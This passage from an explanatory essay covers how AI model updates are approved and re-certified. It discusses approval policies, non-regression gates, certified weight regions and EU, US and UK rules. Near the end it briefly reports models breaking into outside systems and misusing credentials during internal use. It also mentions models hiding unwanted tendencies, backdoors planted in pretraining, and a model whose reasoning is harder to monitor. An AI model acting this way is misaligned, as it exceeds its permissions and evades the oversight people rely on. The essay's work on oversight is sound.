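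In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the final sensitivity under four approval policies.

| Approval policy | Proposals that slowly get worse | Proposals that get better, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
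| Compare with every model approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal only with the most recently approved model allowed bio-creep. Comparing it only with the first model prevented most of the decline, but once the model had improved, an update could lose the improvement and still beat the original. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

That policy guarantees a limit on bad approvals, meaning those in which the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier. With the settings used here, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 review dates is at most 0.2, so the chance of even one is at most 20 percent. Feng and colleagues found that extending this guarantee indefinitely would require the policy to reject many good updates. They suggest that human experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic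 approvals in between. This schedule is better justified than repeating a test on frozen weights, because small errors accumulate between reviews.

The guarantee also assumes that patients and diseases stay the same. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of the models change over time, their policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a model that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that control errors as the population shifts.

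Freezing did very badly in another simulation, where the first model had learned from only 20 patients. Keeping that model meant a sensitivity of 57.4 percent, while the strict policy reached 95.2 percent by approving two or three updates as data accumulated. Few language models start out so poorly trained, so this exaggerates what most developers would lose by freezing. The comparison with language models is also loose because a diagnostic test has two obvious measures of quality while a chatbot has hundreds, and bio-creep can go unnoticed in any that nobody tracks.

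### Proving that an update is no worse

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, address updates that improve a model on average while making it worse for some users. Before testing, the developer divides the model's uses into slices, such as languages or types of task, and sets the largest acceptable loss ε for each. It then tests the old and new models on the same examples. Let D̂ be the measured change in score on a slice, σ the standard error of that measurement, and z about 1.645 for a 5 percent error rate. A developer could release the update if it finds no significant harm, meaning

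D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε,

or only if it has good evidence that any harm is within the limit, meaning

D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

These rules respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose an update lowers the true score by 0.20, the limit is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. The rule based on finding no significant harm releases the update 56 percent of the time, and the stricter rule releases it less than 0.1 percent of the time. Under the lenient rule, a developer can improve its chances of approval by testing less, because fewer tests mean a larger standard error.

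The proposed gate applies the strict rule to every slice and keeps the old model if any slice fails. This caps the chance of releasing an update that exceeds the acceptable loss on any slice at a chosen level, here 5 percent. In a simulation with 32 slices and 512 examples in each, one slice got worse and the others improved. The lenient rule released the update in 99.7 percent of trials, while an exact version of the gate released it in 2.6 percent. The harm exceeded the limit of 0.02 by only 0.002, so the 99.7 percent result doesn't show that the lenient rule would release almost any update.

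The developer also can't keep trying new versions on the same test data until one passes. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed an ordinary 5 percent test, they released a harmful one 97.5 percent of the time. Adjusting the test for the number of candidates reduced this to 3 percent. The developer can instead choose one candidate using separate development data and test it once.

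The gate needs a lot of data. In experiments with real neural networks that recognize handwritten digits, it rejected every update, including some that were better on average. There were only 35 to 37 test examples for each digit, and the acceptable loss was 3 percentage points. By the paper's general formula, the margin of error with 36 examples is about 41 points, so an update would have had to improve on every digit by about 38 points to pass. That was impossible because the old model was already about 95 percent accurate. Even a new version that scored the same as the old one would need about 6,700 examples per digit to pass.

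If an update fails the gate because the developer has too little data, the old model stays in use with any flaws it has, including any the update was supposed to fix. An update meant to add CodeBot's missing refund check might fail because the developer hasn't tested enough requests in Portuguese. It might also pass without adding the check, since the gate only compares the new model with the old one, which omits the check too. The guarantee doesn't cover slices that nobody defined or losses that add up over many releases. Ten updates that each lose an acceptable 2 points could lose 20 in total, unless the developer compares every version with a fixed reference or sets a limit for the whole series.

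### Regions of weights that are safe to use

An update gate tests a candidate after training. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (*Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025) work out before training how far the weights can move. They look for a region around the approved weights in which every model meets a stated standard on the original task. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, a simple correction moves them to the nearest point inside.

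A model that multiplies its input by a single weight might have to output at least 9 when the input is 10. Any weight of at least 0.9 meets this standard. If the approved weight is 1 and further training would lower it to 0.7, the developer sets it to 0.9 instead. For a neural network, the region of allowed weights is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. The method calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer could output for any weights in the box, and uses them to calculate the range for the next layer. If the worst final output in the calculated range meets the standard, then all weights in the box do too.

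In this framework, a freeze is a region containing a single point. A larger region lets the model learn something new without losing its certificate, and it would stop an update from undoing any behavior the certificate covers. For a fragile model like those Bakman and colleagues built, the region would have to be small enough to exclude the damaging update, provided the tests included the questions the model would start to answer badly after that update.

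The calculation becomes less precise as networks get deeper, because each layer widens the range it receives. The method can then certify only tiny changes to the early layers, which effectively freezes them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified small image classifiers and, for larger networks, only the final layer. In their language experiments, frozen commercial models turned text into lists of numbers. The researchers certified and updated a single layer that used those numbers to classify the text, for example as hate speech. The results were useful, often with little loss of accuracy on the new task, but nobody has certified a useful region for all the weights of a large language model.

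The certificate also covers only what the tests measured. With 10,000 test examples and 95 percent confidence, the standard formula adds a margin of about 1.2 percentage points for sampling error, so the certificate can't rule out rare flaws. CodeBot could drift anywhere in a certified region and still omit the refund check, perhaps more often than before.

A developer that changes its system every week must also track which findings still apply. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), attaches each finding to a hash of the exact file it describes, together with the test results and the conditions under which they hold. A high-level claim, such as "this system answers truthfully", depends on several of these findings. Zhao's prototype software recalculates the whole argument after each change and blocks a release that breaks the developer's safety policy. It has so far been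 demonstrated on one system, which looks up documents. Its rules for combining findings are also assumptions. In one example, two models working together are assigned the lower of their two robustness scores, although two components that are each safe can be unsafe in combination.

### What the rules require after approval

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system complies with the Act. As with the FDA's predetermined change control plans, changes that the provider described in advance do not count. An undiscovered flaw in a frozen system never triggers the rule, because the system has not been modified. For that case,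 the Act requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

General-purpose models have separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Nothing limits these evaluations to new models, so the office could use them as re-certification.

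Most companies show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter comes closer than any other current rule to a system of triggers. Signatories agree to update a model's risk report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example after a serious incident, a significant change in the model's tools or uses, or a major advance in evaluation methods. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, but can skip this if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. A frozen model will often qualify for this exemption. The exemption is reasonable because repeating a test adds little, but it makes the triggers more important, and the company itself largely judges whether one has occurred.

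Martino Lena objects to the code because companies decide for themselves what to disclose and what counts as an adequate justification. She points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI released the model anyway, relied on its alignment as the main safeguard, and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. That decision may be defensible, but it is a judgment about acceptable risk that better measurements would not settle. She proposes that the AI Office publish a standard list of the points at which companies make such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring after release, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them.

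California's SB 53 also leaves much to the developer. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The incident reports could prompt someone to re-examine a frozen model, but the law creates no certificate that anyone could withdraw. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

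The federal scheme in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and focuses on the period before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which models have advanced hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to a first group of trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The federation suggests adding independent research centers as assessors. Access before the first release also doesn't help with a model that crosses the threshold later because someone has given it better tools.

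Britain has the expertise for re-testing but not the legal powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the AI Security Institute can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. If the institute re-tested an approved model and found a serious flaw, it could tell the developer, but the government would have no AI-specific power to take the model out of service.

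Developers have started to commit voluntarily to more than a single test before release. The heads of leading AI companies have committed to hosting embedded assessments, and OpenAI has named its first four evaluators. Companies can change these promises, as some have before, but the promises provide for repeated examination by outsiders with inside access, which none of the laws described here guarantees.

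### Starting before release

Approval before release comes too late for some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue unintended goals while working as an agent on the company's own systems. Testing before release makes sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but METR considers it necessary but insufficient for powerful AI models. It recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and try to forecast those abilities before training.

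When METR published this argument in January 2025, it rested mostly on what might happen, but the incidents of 2026 have made it much stronger. Several of the models that broke into outside systems or misused credentials were still in testing or internal use, so a certificate issued at release could not have prevented the harm. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks are emerging earlier, during development, and that several practices for managing them have not kept up. The institute wants to help developers establish best practice, which could later become formal standards, and says it is not seeking to impose requirements. The parliamentary committee goes further and lists insufficient controls on training and internal use among the gaps the government should close.

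Earlier checks can also make the final evaluation more informative. Tools that compare a model's internal activity before and after it acquired a flaw work only if the developer saved a checkpoint from before the flaw. Evaluators who follow a model through training can check the data and the random numbers while there is still time to replace them. They may also see an unwanted tendency before the model learns to hide it.

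An early test can't replace a later one, because harmless training can bring out a flaw that rarely showed before. This happened with the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining.
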